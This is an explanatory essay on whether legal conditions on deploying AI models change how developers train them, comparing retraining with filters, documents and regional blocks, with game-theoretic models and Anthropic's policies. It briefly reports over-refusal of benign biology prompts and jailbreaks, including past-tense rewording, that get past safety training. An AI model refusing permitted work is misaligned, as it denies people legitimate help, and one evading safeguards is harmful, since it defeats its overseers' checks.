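# Can Rules on Deployment Shape How Developers Train and Align AI Models?

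## How a model is made and where a deployment rule can touch it

A deployment rule is a legal or contractual condition on releasing, selling, buying or using an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The European Union sets such conditions for companies that offer general-purpose models on its market. Several American states restrict what chatbots may do with children or people who want therapy. Eight states have sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over harm to its users. Governments can also set conditions in their contracts to buy AI.

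Most of these rules start to apply when a model reaches a buyer or a user, after the developer has done most of the training that shapes its behaviour. In response, the developer may go back and train the model differently, or may leave it unchanged and add a filter, lengthen the contract or block customers in one state. People who study AI policy disagree about which usually happens. The answer depends on how developers build a model and which parts they can change at little expense.

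### From data to weights

A general-purpose model is a neural network, a program whose output depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training means adjusting those numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review with advisers from about 30 countries, divides the work into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. In practice the stages overlap, and different companies sometimes handle different stages.

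Developers begin by gathering text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates and filter out some private or harmful content. This is the earliest point where a rule could affect the weights, since a model has difficulty learning what its data leave out. But *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the same series of reviews, found signs that filtering works less well against simple abilities, such as writing offensive text, than against complex ones, such as helping with weapons development. Developers also can't be sure of catching every harmful passage in datasets this large.

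The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict its training data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no consistent way of responding to users. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers have a strong reason not to repeat this stage just to correct one behaviour.

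Some researchers now use a stage in between, called midtraining, to influence behaviour early. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes training a base model on ordinary-looking documents that contain facts, rules or motivations meant to shape what it does later. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), the base model itself generates the documents, which teach it to reason about safety before it learns to follow instructions.

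Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts from a written account of how the model should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the company's guidelines as a target to train toward and to test against. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new "constitution" for them in January 2026 and uses it at several stages of training. Such a text then has to become training material, and developers have several ways of doing that:

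- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from sample conversations with good answers.
- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.
- With AI feedback, a model does some of the rating. Claude, for instance, writes sample conversations and ranks possible responses against the constitution.
- In refusal training, the examples teach the model to decline certain requests. Developers often add adversarial training, in which they write attacks that get round the refusals and train the model to resist them.

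Written guidelines are the most obvious way for a law to enter training. OpenAI's fixed rules, which neither users nor business customers can override, already include prohibitions on illegal behaviour. OpenAI says it usually revises its guidelines in response to public feedback, problems found internally, changes in its own policies, and new products. It does not list new laws, though these could lead to a change in policy. OpenAI also concedes that training can lag behind the guidelines and that a model may generalise from its training in unintended ways. An amended guideline is therefore evidence of what a developer intends, but the model's behaviour needs to be measured separately.

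Post-training takes much less computing time than pretraining in projects that publish their figures. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a model whose developers released their data and methods, pretraining and midtraining took about 47 days and post-training about 9, on a cluster of 1,024 chips. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 chip-hours of post-training out of 250,000, or 1.6%. Both models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and post-training's share is probably higher at the largest companies because recent gains in ability have come increasingly from it.

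### Everything around the weights

Developers alternate post-training with evaluation (structured tests of what the model can do and how it behaves) until the results meet their specification. They then build the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content filters.

System-level safeguards are protections in the system around a model rather than in the model's weights. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 2* explains two common ones. A system prompt is a set of hidden instructions that the product adds to every user request. Input and output filters, often small AI models themselves, detect and block forbidden content. Account checks and regional blocks are also system-level safeguards.

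Release can take the form of a chat application, a programming interface (API) through which other companies' software sends requests to the model, or a download of the weights. The choice greatly affects how far a rule reaches. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, point out that a restriction in the provider's serving software binds only that provider's service, whereas a restriction in the weights is present in every copy. Developers also use models internally, sometimes long before the public can, and a condition on sale need not apply to that use.

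After release, developers watch how people use the product and adjust it, often by further fine-tuning. Rules that take effect only at this last stage can therefore still change the model's weights. For example, a lawsuit can affect the next update even though it comes too late to affect earlier training.

### Four kinds of rule

Deployment rules differ in when they act and who enforces them.

- A market access condition applies before or while a developer offers a model in a jurisdiction, and a regulator enforces it.
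- A procurement condition applies when a public body buys a model or renews a contract, and the buyer enforces it by rejecting the bid or ending the deal.
- Liability applies after harm has occurred, and injured people or public prosecutors enforce it through the courts.
- An incident-reporting duty applies when something goes wrong in use, and the authority entitled to receive the report enforces it.

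The AI Office, part of the European Commission, regulates general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026, *Global AI Governance Overview*). Laws often mix types of rule. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes a statute that, from January 1, 2027, prohibits a dozen features in companion chatbots that talk with minors. The statute works as a condition on staying in the market, but the state attorney general enforces it by suing, and a court could order damages or shut the chatbot down.

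The wording of a rule also affects how directly it bears on training. New York's law prohibits particular behaviour and lets the developer choose how to comply. A California law of September 2026 requires developers to assess risks to children, show what they did about them and submit to an independent audit. A few texts mention training explicitly, including the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which lists filtering training data as one example of a safety measure.

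### One ban, four responses

Suppose a state forbids chatbots from telling users what dose of a prescription drug to take, and fines the provider for each violation. General information, such as what a drug treats, remains legal. The provider sells one general-purpose model in many countries.

The provider could change training. Staff would add a clause to the behaviour guidelines, produce conversations on both sides of the line between general information and a personal dose, and train the next version to send users with dosing questions to a pharmacist. The computing cost is modest. The larger burdens are the staff's work and side effects, because a model that learns to refuse one kind of request may begin to refuse similar ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) put 141 identical biology prompts to three successive versions of Claude Opus and found 23 new refusals in the latest, 21 of them on benign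 requests, with no gain in catching harmful ones. Retraining would take weeks or months, and users everywhere would get the more cautious model unless the provider taught it to take location into account. The new behaviour would reach every product built on those weights, but it would not be permanent. Attackers can get round refusals, other firms can train them away, and the provider's own next model may lose them. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested models on a pseudo-scientific claim about human genetics. Two refused to rate it, and both refusals had weakened by the next release.

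Safeguards around the model are faster to put in place. The provider could add a line to the system prompt the same day and a dosing filter soon after, and could switch both on for one state alone. Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers, filters built to stop users from tricking Claude into harmful answers, raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The next generation, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, passes all traffic through a light screen and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more computing. According to *Exstill* (2026), Anthropic now puts the overhead at roughly 1% of computing, with 0.05% of harmless queries refused. A filter works only while the provider runs it. Downloaded copies of the weights come without it, and if the state repeals the ban, the provider can remove the filter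 in an afternoon.

Documents and procedures are the easiest things to change. The provider could forbid dosing questions in its terms of use, add a warning and file a risk assessment, all without changing the model's answers. OpenAI did something similar in October 2025, when it revised its usage policies and rumours spread that ChatGPT would no longer give medical or legal advice. The company replied that the model's behaviour had not changed, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* recounts. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, the lawyer Oliver Roberts called the new terms "just a shift in liability". Changing documents alone would not satisfy a ban on the answers themselves, though it might satisfy a duty to have a policy. Some procedures do affect training, however, since a new test that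 can hold back a release gives engineers a reason to retrain the model.

Finally, the provider could withhold the product from the state or split it into versions. AEI, an American think tank, reported that the therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois after the state banned AI therapy. Blocking is quick and needs little engineering, but the provider loses its revenue from the state. For a general chatbot, leaving a whole state over one topic would be drastic, particularly if the fines are low. In IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, Gerke doubted that the Illinois maximum of $10,000 would deter companies. Providers have more reason to split their products as state laws diverge. Utah lets therapy chatbots operate if they disclose that they are AI and protect users' data, and Quartz (2026) notes that a product that is lawful there may break the Illinois ban. A separate set of weights for each state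 would need its own testing and upkeep, so a provider is more likely to use the same model with different filters.

For a narrow ban with a short deadline, responses that leave the weights alone are cheaper and faster, but training is more durable. Providers can also combine them by adding a filter this month and retraining for the next version. Bengio and colleagues describe such layering as normal practice because every safeguard has weaknesses.

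### What would show that a rule changed training

Outsiders seldom see how a leading developer trains its models, so they must infer any change from several kinds of evidence. The most basic is a comparison of models' answers to the same questions before and after the rule. *RefusalBench* compared successive releases this way and found no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It found that 4.7 was clearly stricter, which shows when the change happened but not why.

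Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. A model's results vary from one run to the next. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which repeated runs of the same version disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, so a shift of a few percentage points may be noise. The standard used to judge models can also change. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) report that compliance with OpenAI's guidelines rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, but caution that some of the rise comes from judging older models by rules written after their training. Behaviour can also change while the model's name stays the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested one OpenAI endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had reversed.

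A change in training should also persist when the filters and system prompt are gone. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o referred troubled users to outside help 40 times as often in the chat application as through the API. One model in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* refused in all fifteen runs on its web interface, but the same version answered through the API without objection. Anyone who tested only the application would have attributed behaviour to the model that may have come from the software around it. Testing through the API is imperfect because providers can filter that traffic too. If the weights are downloadable, testers can run the model on their own machines, which is a much cleaner test.

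Timing helps connect a change in a model to a rule. The change should come after the rule became likely, rather than after it took effect, because firms prepare for laws in advance. It should also come late enough to allow for a training cycle. A change that fits this timing proves little alone, because new versions differ from old ones for many reasons. Across the eight releases in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models refused less than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model, from China, refused more.

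A developer's statement that its engineers retrained a model because of a particular law is direct evidence of motive, which no outside test can provide. But companies like to look compliant, so such a statement deserves more weight when it includes technical detail or is made under oath.

The hardest evidence to obtain is a comparison with developers whom the rule does not cover. If they changed in the same way at the same time, the rule was probably not the cause. But large developers sell almost everywhere, so few are outside the rule's reach. Comparing models from different countries does not isolate the effect of regulation either, because, as Liu and colleagues note, the models also differ in training data, architecture and alignment choices. They instead kept each request fixed and changed only the country it concerned. A tester could do the same with the dosing ban by asking one question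 as a resident of the state and again as a resident of its neighbour. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) compares generations of models from a single company, but the paper acknowledges that even this comparison cannot establish regulation as the cause, since model size, architecture and alignment policy changed together.

Three other causes often produce the same pattern that a deployment rule would. One is publicity. ChatGPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-4o in Kirgis and colleagues' tests of the chat application, and it came out the same summer that many news reports described chatbots feeding users' delusions. Another is customer demand, since a hospital that buys an assistant has its own reasons to want one that does not guess at doses. The last is earlier practice. Bengio and colleagues counted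 at least 12 companies that had published safety frameworks for their most capable models by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year before. If a law then requires such a framework, the main companies it covers may already comply. Similarly, if the provider had trained its model to decline dosing questions a year before the ban because hospitals asked for it, every answer would obey the new law, but the law would not have changed the model's weights.

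## The case that conditions on release change training

AI companies pay for training because they expect to earn the money back from the finished model. A rule on which models may be sold therefore affects which training is worth paying for, even though it applies only after training ends. On this view, regulators can influence training without supervising it, as long as developers anticipate the rule, as they already anticipate what customers will want when they train a model.

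Suppose a developer expects to earn $1 billion from a market if its model passes a required test of behaviour. The model currently has a 60% chance of passing, and extra post-training would raise that to 90%. The extra training is then worth up to $300 million to the developer. But if a cheap filter alone would raise the chance to 85%, retraining would add only five percentage points, worth $50 million. A condition on release therefore affects training less when developers can pass more of the test without changing the model's weights.

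The argument is therefore strongest for behaviour that filters handle badly. A filter works best when a single message clearly breaks a rule, such as one that gives a drug dose. A rule against encouraging delusions or emotional dependence is harder to enforce with a filter, because the harm may build up over a long conversation in which no single sentence breaks the rule. Blocking an answer also doesn't give the user the better one they needed, whereas training can teach the model to give it. And when people download a model's weights, the filters don't come with them, so only training can affect how those copies behave.

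Training can also cost less in the long run, because the developer pays for a round of training once but pays for a filter's computing power on every request. But this advantage has shrunk as filters like Anthropic's have become much cheaper to run.

In one well-documented case, a release condition that a company set for itself changed what its engineers worked on. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stricter safeguards for models above certain capability levels. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes it as a "forcing function" that led the company to develop stronger protection against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the latest rewriting of the policy at Anthropic, says he believes the company would not otherwise have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks, which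 are prompts that trick a model past its safeguards. Researchers prioritized this work largely because of the policy. Staff in other departments then had to build the safeguards into products, reduce their cost and deal with customers whose harmless requests the safeguards blocked.

This is insiders' testimony about motive, and its detail lends it some credibility. But the safeguards were classifiers, which are separate from the model's weights. The case shows that a launch condition can redirect engineering effort, but it doesn't show that the effort goes into training.

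### A game with one provider and one downstream firm

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study the incentive argument as a game. A provider trains a general-purpose model, and a downstream firm adapts it for a particular use. The game runs as follows:

1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the provider, the downstream firm or both.
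2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The provider brings the model to a safety level β₀, or walks away.
4. The downstream firm raises safety to a final level β₁, or walks away.
5. The companies share the revenue from the finished product.

If either company walks away, both get nothing. In the simplest version of the game, customers pay only for safety, so revenue is a constant r times the final safety level. Each company's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds, which makes every further improvement more expensive than the last. If δ is the provider's share of revenue, the payoffs are:

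- Provider: U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Downstream firm: U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Suppose c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and the companies split revenue equally. The downstream firm moves last, so the solution starts with its choice. It earns 0.5 for each unit of safety it adds. Adding an amount x costs x², so the marginal cost is 2x, and the firm stops where 2x = 0.5, at x = 0.25, whatever the provider has done. The provider faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.25² = 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

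Suppose the regulator then sets a floor of 0.49 for the downstream firm alone, slightly below what the market already delivers. If the provider invests nothing, the downstream firm must supply the whole 0.49. This costs it 0.49² = 0.2401 and its revenue is 0.245, so it keeps 0.0049, just enough to stay in business. The provider keeps its full revenue of 0.245, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. It therefore invests nothing, and final safety falls to 0.49.

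The weak floor backfires because the provider no longer loses by doing too little. Without the floor, a provider that did nothing would have had a product of safety 0.25 and a payoff of 0.125. With the floor, the law obliges the downstream firm to raise safety to the required level. The loss of safety can be larger than in this example, because any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect. A floor of 0.38, for instance, brings final safety down to 0.38. If the floor is below 0.375, the provider does better by investing as before, so the floor changes nothing.

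The table compares several sets of floors, using Laufer and colleagues' formulas and an equal split throughout.

| Floor on provider | Floor on downstream firm | Provider's safety level | Final safety | Provider's payoff | Downstream firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| None | 1 | 0.293 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
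| 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With floors of 0.5 and 1, each company receives half of a revenue of 1 and spends 0.5² = 0.25, so each keeps 0.25. A floor of 1 on the downstream firm alone achieves the same final safety, but the provider contributes only enough to stop the firm from walking away. The provider's contribution rises from 0.25 to 0.293, while the downstream firm adds most of the safety and makes no profit. A strict downstream rule can therefore make the product much safer while barely changing how the provider trains the general model.

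The provider withdraws completely under the 0.49 floor only because the split is fixed. In Laufer and colleagues' proof, the companies instead choose the split after they know about the floor, to maximise their joint payoff. The provider then takes 351/400 of the revenue, about 88%, and invests 0.245. Final safety still falls to 0.49, but the provider's investment hardly changes.

Safety floors can backfire with other numbers too. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed split that gives both companies something, some floor just below the unregulated safety level will backfire. The range of harmful floors is wider when the provider's share is larger. Weak floors aimed mainly at the downstream firm also backfired in their simulations of 49,686 games in which customers pay for performance as well as safety. In further simulations with a floor on the downstream firm alone, the provider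 invested only in performance and left safety to that firm.

### Regulation as a commitment device

In the example, both companies prefer floors of 0.5 and 1 to having no rules, since each earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. Promising each other to invest more would not achieve the same result, because once the provider has brought safety to 0.5, the downstream firm earns more by breaking its promise. It earns 0.25 if it keeps the promise, but 0.3125 if it adds only its usual 0.25 and stops at 0.75. The broken promise leaves the provider with 0.125, less than the 0.1875 it would have earned with no deal, so a provider that expects this never makes the investment.

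Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device. The floors guarantee that each company will do what it promised, and both would be willing to pay for that guarantee. The researchers prove that for any split that gives both companies something, floors slightly above the unregulated levels leave both better off. They suggest this may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

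Anthropic gave a slightly different explanation when it endorsed SB 53, a California law that makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. It argued that without the law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programmes. A California State Senate press release likewise presents the bill as turning voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". This reasoning is similar to that of Laufer and colleagues, but their proof doesn't cover competition between providers, because their game has only one provider and the broken promise is between a supplier and its customer.

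Anthropic's experience shows how rivalry can weaken a voluntary promise. In February 2026 the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to separate the measures it would take regardless of what others did from those it recommended for the whole industry. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic repeats that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the company no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if a competitor has already released one. A commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time.

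Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for revision, and that a rigid promise can tie a company to measures that turn out to be bad for safety. Both points bear on legislation, because a company can't rewrite a law on its own. A law is therefore a firmer commitment than a company policy, but a badly chosen requirement is also harder to correct.

### A game with several competing firms

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a more favourable result for weak rules. In the paper's setup, one provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model in customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses money or reputation. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it over the fee for using the model, adds its own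 safety training, and decides how much to sell.

Tsoy measures safety training by the amount of data it uses, and assumes that accidents become rarer according to a scaling law, a regular relationship between the amount of training data and the rate of errors. A firm's cost per unit sold is

cᵢ = a + b/(kᵢ + n^ρ)^β

The provider's safety data is n and the firm's own is kᵢ. The constant a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b is the accident cost that training can reduce, and β sets how quickly training reduces it. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general data help a travel agency less than data about its own customers. If ρ is one half, for example, 100 of the provider's examples are worth 10 of the firm's.

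Each firm keeps adding data until another example would cost more than the accidents it prevents. Every firm therefore has a target level of safety, and it makes up the difference between that target and what the provider's data contribute. If the target is 30 and the provider's data contribute 10, the firm adds 20. If the provider quadruples its data from 100 to 400 examples, its contribution rises to 20 and the firm adds only 10. Total safety stays at 30 unless the provider's contribution alone exceeds the target.

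The provider's training helps all the firms it supplies, but the provider captures only part of the benefit through fees, so it may train less than would maximise the industry's profit. The firms would collectively gain by paying for more training, but they cannot arrange this because they negotiate separately. The firms themselves generally invest more than would maximise joint profit because they compete with one another.

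In Tsoy's model, a safety floor on the firms never reduces total safety. It has no effect unless it is above the firms' own target, in which case they add data until they reach it and the provider trains at least as much as before. A floor on the provider directly increases its training if the floor is higher than the level the provider would have chosen anyway.

However, a downstream floor often doesn't change the provider's training. Suppose a regulator requires the firms in the example above to reach a total of 40. Each firm now adds 30 instead of 20, and the provider stays at 100 examples. Another example from the provider reduces the data the firms must add by the same amount whether they must reach 30 or 40, so the provider has no new reason to add one. It responds to a downstream floor only if it was already doing all the safety training itself. Although the two models differ on backfiring,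 both imply that a condition on the provider changes the general model more reliably. In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability for accidents from the firms to the provider does not change the provider's training, because the provider passes the cost on in its fees.

Very strict floors can drive companies out. Firms that use AI may stop if compliance costs more than the model saves them, and the provider may leave the market if it can no longer make a profit. Anthropic responded differently when its own policy was too demanding. The policy's higher tiers seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers, possibly within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. Staff could attempt long shots, or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline stayed far off. The company rewrote the policy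 instead. If the condition were a law, a developer would have to persuade legislators to change it or comply only with its wording.

### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the backfiring in the earlier model to its simple quadratic costs and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. The disagreement stems largely from different assumptions about how the downstream firm behaves before any rule exists and when the companies settle the price.

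In Laufer and colleagues' game, an unregulated firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety however safe the provider has made it, so a provider that does less ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. Under a weak floor, the firm must make up any shortfall the provider leaves, which lets the provider do less. Tsoy's firms already make up any shortfall from a fixed target of their own, so a floor below that target gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back.

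The timing of the negotiation determines whether a provider loses money by doing less work. In Laufer and colleagues' paper, the companies agree on how to split revenue before the provider does any work, so the provider keeps its share even if it contributes nothing to safety. In Tsoy's paper, firms negotiate after they see how well the provider has trained the model. A firm that must do more training itself will pay a lower fee, so the provider earns less if it cuts back.

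Which paper's model fits better probably varies by business. A long contract that covers future versions of an AI model resembles Laufer and colleagues' arrangement. A firm that tests a finished AI model and then negotiates a price is closer to Tsoy's. But Tsoy's result also requires that firms bear the cost of accidents and can train the AI model further. A small company that only writes a system prompt may be unable to do that training, and a floor might keep it out of the market.

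### What both models leave out

Neither model compares training with filtering. Laufer and colleagues represent safety as a single number, which the provider could raise by either method. Tsoy counts only improvements from more data and training, and so assumes that companies comply by changing the weights. Both models can show when a company would spend more on safety, but not whether it would spend the money on training.

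They also barely address catastrophic risk. Tsoy explicitly excludes it and deals only with less serious errors that scaling laws can describe. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the companies value safety only because customers pay for it, and neither company's payoff includes harm to anyone else. Yet a model that helped someone build a weapon could injure people who had never used the model, with no smaller accidents beforehand to warn the developer. Customers have little reason to pay for protection against such an event, so nearly all the incentive to prevent it would have to come from the rule.

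A rule can supply that incentive only if a regulator can tell whether an AI system complies. In both models, a regulator can measure safety exactly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current tests are unreliable measures of both what AI systems can do and how they behave. In one case it cites, error-prone systems scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones. In another, researchers got past safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. If a test can't distinguish a safe system from one that merely scores well, a release condition based on that test rewards both equally.

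Anthropic had the same difficulty when its models came close to some of its own thresholds and staff could not determine whether they had crossed them. By early 2026 the models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that it was high. A longer laboratory study was also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

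Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, and Laufer and colleagues assume penalties strict enough that nobody breaks a rule. In the worked example with floors of 0.5 and 1, suppose the provider secretly stops at 0.293 and the downstream firm still reaches 1. The provider earns 0.414 instead of 0.25, a gain of 0.164. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the fine must exceed 1.64 to deter it, which is more than the product's entire revenue of 1. The downstream firm would gain only 0.0625 by stopping at 0.75, so a fine above 0.625 would deter it. In this example, the provider has more to gain from cheating, and its training is also the part that outsiders find hardest to inspect.

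Inspectors also need a reason to do their work well. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a market of regulators who earn a bounty for catching unsafe AI companies. In the model, good detection costs regulators money, and the bounties fail to sustain it. Companies that had been behaving safely would return to unsafe practices once the regulators gave up, and the remaining regulators would offer only "a false impression of safety".

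## The case that developers comply around the model instead

Even when inspectors enforce a rule perfectly, the developer decides how to meet it. If a filter satisfies the inspector, the developer has little reason to pay for retraining as well. On this view, most deployment rules will change the software around a model, where the company sells it, and what documents the company keeps, but will leave the model's weights largely unchanged.

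The argument rests on cost, speed and doubt about how long a rule will last, because courts can strike laws down and legislators can amend them. The EU has already postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028 (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, *Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026).

Suppose a developer could comply with a new rule by retraining its model, at a one-off cost of $6 million in staff time, testing and lost business from customers who dislike a more cautious model. A filter would do the same job for $2 million a year. If the rule is certain to last ten years, retraining is cheaper. But if there is an even chance that the rule will be gone in a year, the developer can run the filter for that year and retrain only if the rule survives, at an expected cost of $2 million plus half of $6 million, or $5 million. With these figures, starting with the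 filter is cheaper on average whenever the rule has less than a two-thirds chance of surviving the first year.

Regional blocks are also easy to undo. Some companies have launched products late in the EU while selling them elsewhere, which costs them revenue but doesn't commit them to anything. If this reasoning is right, developers will retrain late, and only for rules that look permanent.

### How a filter stands in for training

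The usual filter is a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. Developers train it on examples of harmful and harmless text to score new text for harmfulness. An input classifier scores the user's request before the main model answers, and an output classifier scores the answer as the main model writes it. If either score passes a threshold, the software stops the exchange or substitutes a standard refusal.

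Setting the threshold is partly a business decision, because a stricter filter also blocks more harmless requests. Even at the 0.05% error rate of Anthropic's current filters, a service that received 100 million harmless queries a day would wrongly block 50,000 of them.

Engineers can revise a classifier in days because it is separate from the main model and usually much smaller. When someone finds a way past it, they write or generate examples of the new method, train the classifier on them, check it against ordinary traffic and deploy it. They don't have to retest the main model's abilities, since that model hasn't changed. If the new classifier works badly, they can restore the old one.

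Adding a filter leaves the main model as likely to produce the forbidden answer as it was before. Anyone who gets past the filter, steals the weights or uses the model inside the company without the filter will get the original behaviour. Refusal training can prevent some of these answers, and Chinese providers use both filters and refusal training for political topics.

A dispute in the summer of 2026 showed how well filters suit a government that wants a problem fixed quickly. The United States had imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most advanced models, because of a jailbreak technique. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Poireault reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are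 Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

Here a government set a condition on distribution, the developer was losing sales every day, and the visible technical response was a filter. Retraining would probably have kept the models off the market for longer. Anthropic could also have trained later models to resist the same technique, so the episode doesn't rule out a slower effect on training.

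### Anthropic's pause on general release

In November 2026 Anthropic stopped offering new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve, a decision its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep pace with development. Under this policy, the public release of a fully trained model depends on progress on its filters.

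No law required the pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral" and presents them as first steps towards legislation he wants. The company also faced other pressures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that criticism from the AI safety community was mounting and that the company's shares rose on the news. The pause is therefore weak evidence of how companies respond to law, but better evidence of what engineers would work on if a law made release depend on preventing misuse.

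The same essay also announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says the main purpose was to improve the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment.

The two decisions match Amodei's distinction between two dangers, misuse and loss of control. He writes that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Whether humans lose control of a model depends, in his account, on how carefully the developer trains it and how well researchers can see what it is doing internally. If other developers divide the work in the same way, a rule against misuse would mostly produce better filters, while a rule about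 loss of control would be harder to meet without changing training.

### Symbolic compliance

A filter at least changes what users receive, but if a duty is vague enough, a company may not have to change even that. It can comply symbolically, by adopting policies and documents that satisfy the rule on paper while its practices stay the same. Lauren Edelman described this pattern in American employers' response to antidiscrimination law, and Ari Waldman later found it in companies' response to privacy law. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) applies both scholars' work to AI.

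The process starts with a law that sets a goal without defining what counts as reaching it. Companies need to show that they are complying, so they hire compliance staff, write policies and set up review procedures. When a dispute reaches court, judges treat these procedures as evidence of due diligence, even if what the companies do hasn't otherwise changed. Companies learn that having the procedures is enough, and in practice the law gradually comes to require the procedures instead of the goal.

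The ban on drug doses described earlier leaves little room for this, because an inspector can ask the chatbot for a dose. Suppose the state had instead told providers to take "reasonable steps" against harmful medical advice. A provider could appoint a medical safety officer, commission a yearly risk assessment and keep minutes of every meeting. If a patient sued, the provider could cite all of this in court, even though the chatbot might be giving the same answers as before. The theory therefore predicts that providers will respond to vague duties with paperwork, but will add at least a filter when a duty names a specific behaviour.

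Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of how people in industry work on the fairness, privacy, transparency and safety of AI. More than 120 reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. In several studies, staff worried that it was turning into a box-ticking exercise. The closest match to Edelman's pattern comes from a few studies of finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and antidiscrimination laws already applied. Companies in these fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

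The review also found that the tools available to staff mostly evaluate a model's outputs. Few help with earlier stages, such as labelling data or choosing what the model should predict. A company that relies on these tools will tend to discover problems late, when patching the model is easier than retraining it.

Some evidence in the review favours the opposite view. Staff often used existing and expected laws, including the EU's AI Act, to win money and support for their work. Studies from 2024 and 2025 also describe teams that check training data for bias from the start of a project, which earlier studies seldom found. Regulation may have contributed to that change, but company policy and public debate also changed over the same years.

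Most of the studies relied on interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews reveal frustration and office politics well, but they can't show whether a law changed a model's weights. Most of the studies also concern older predictive systems. Deng and colleagues list companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic among the places researchers still need to study.

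### Traces of the AI Act on Hugging Face

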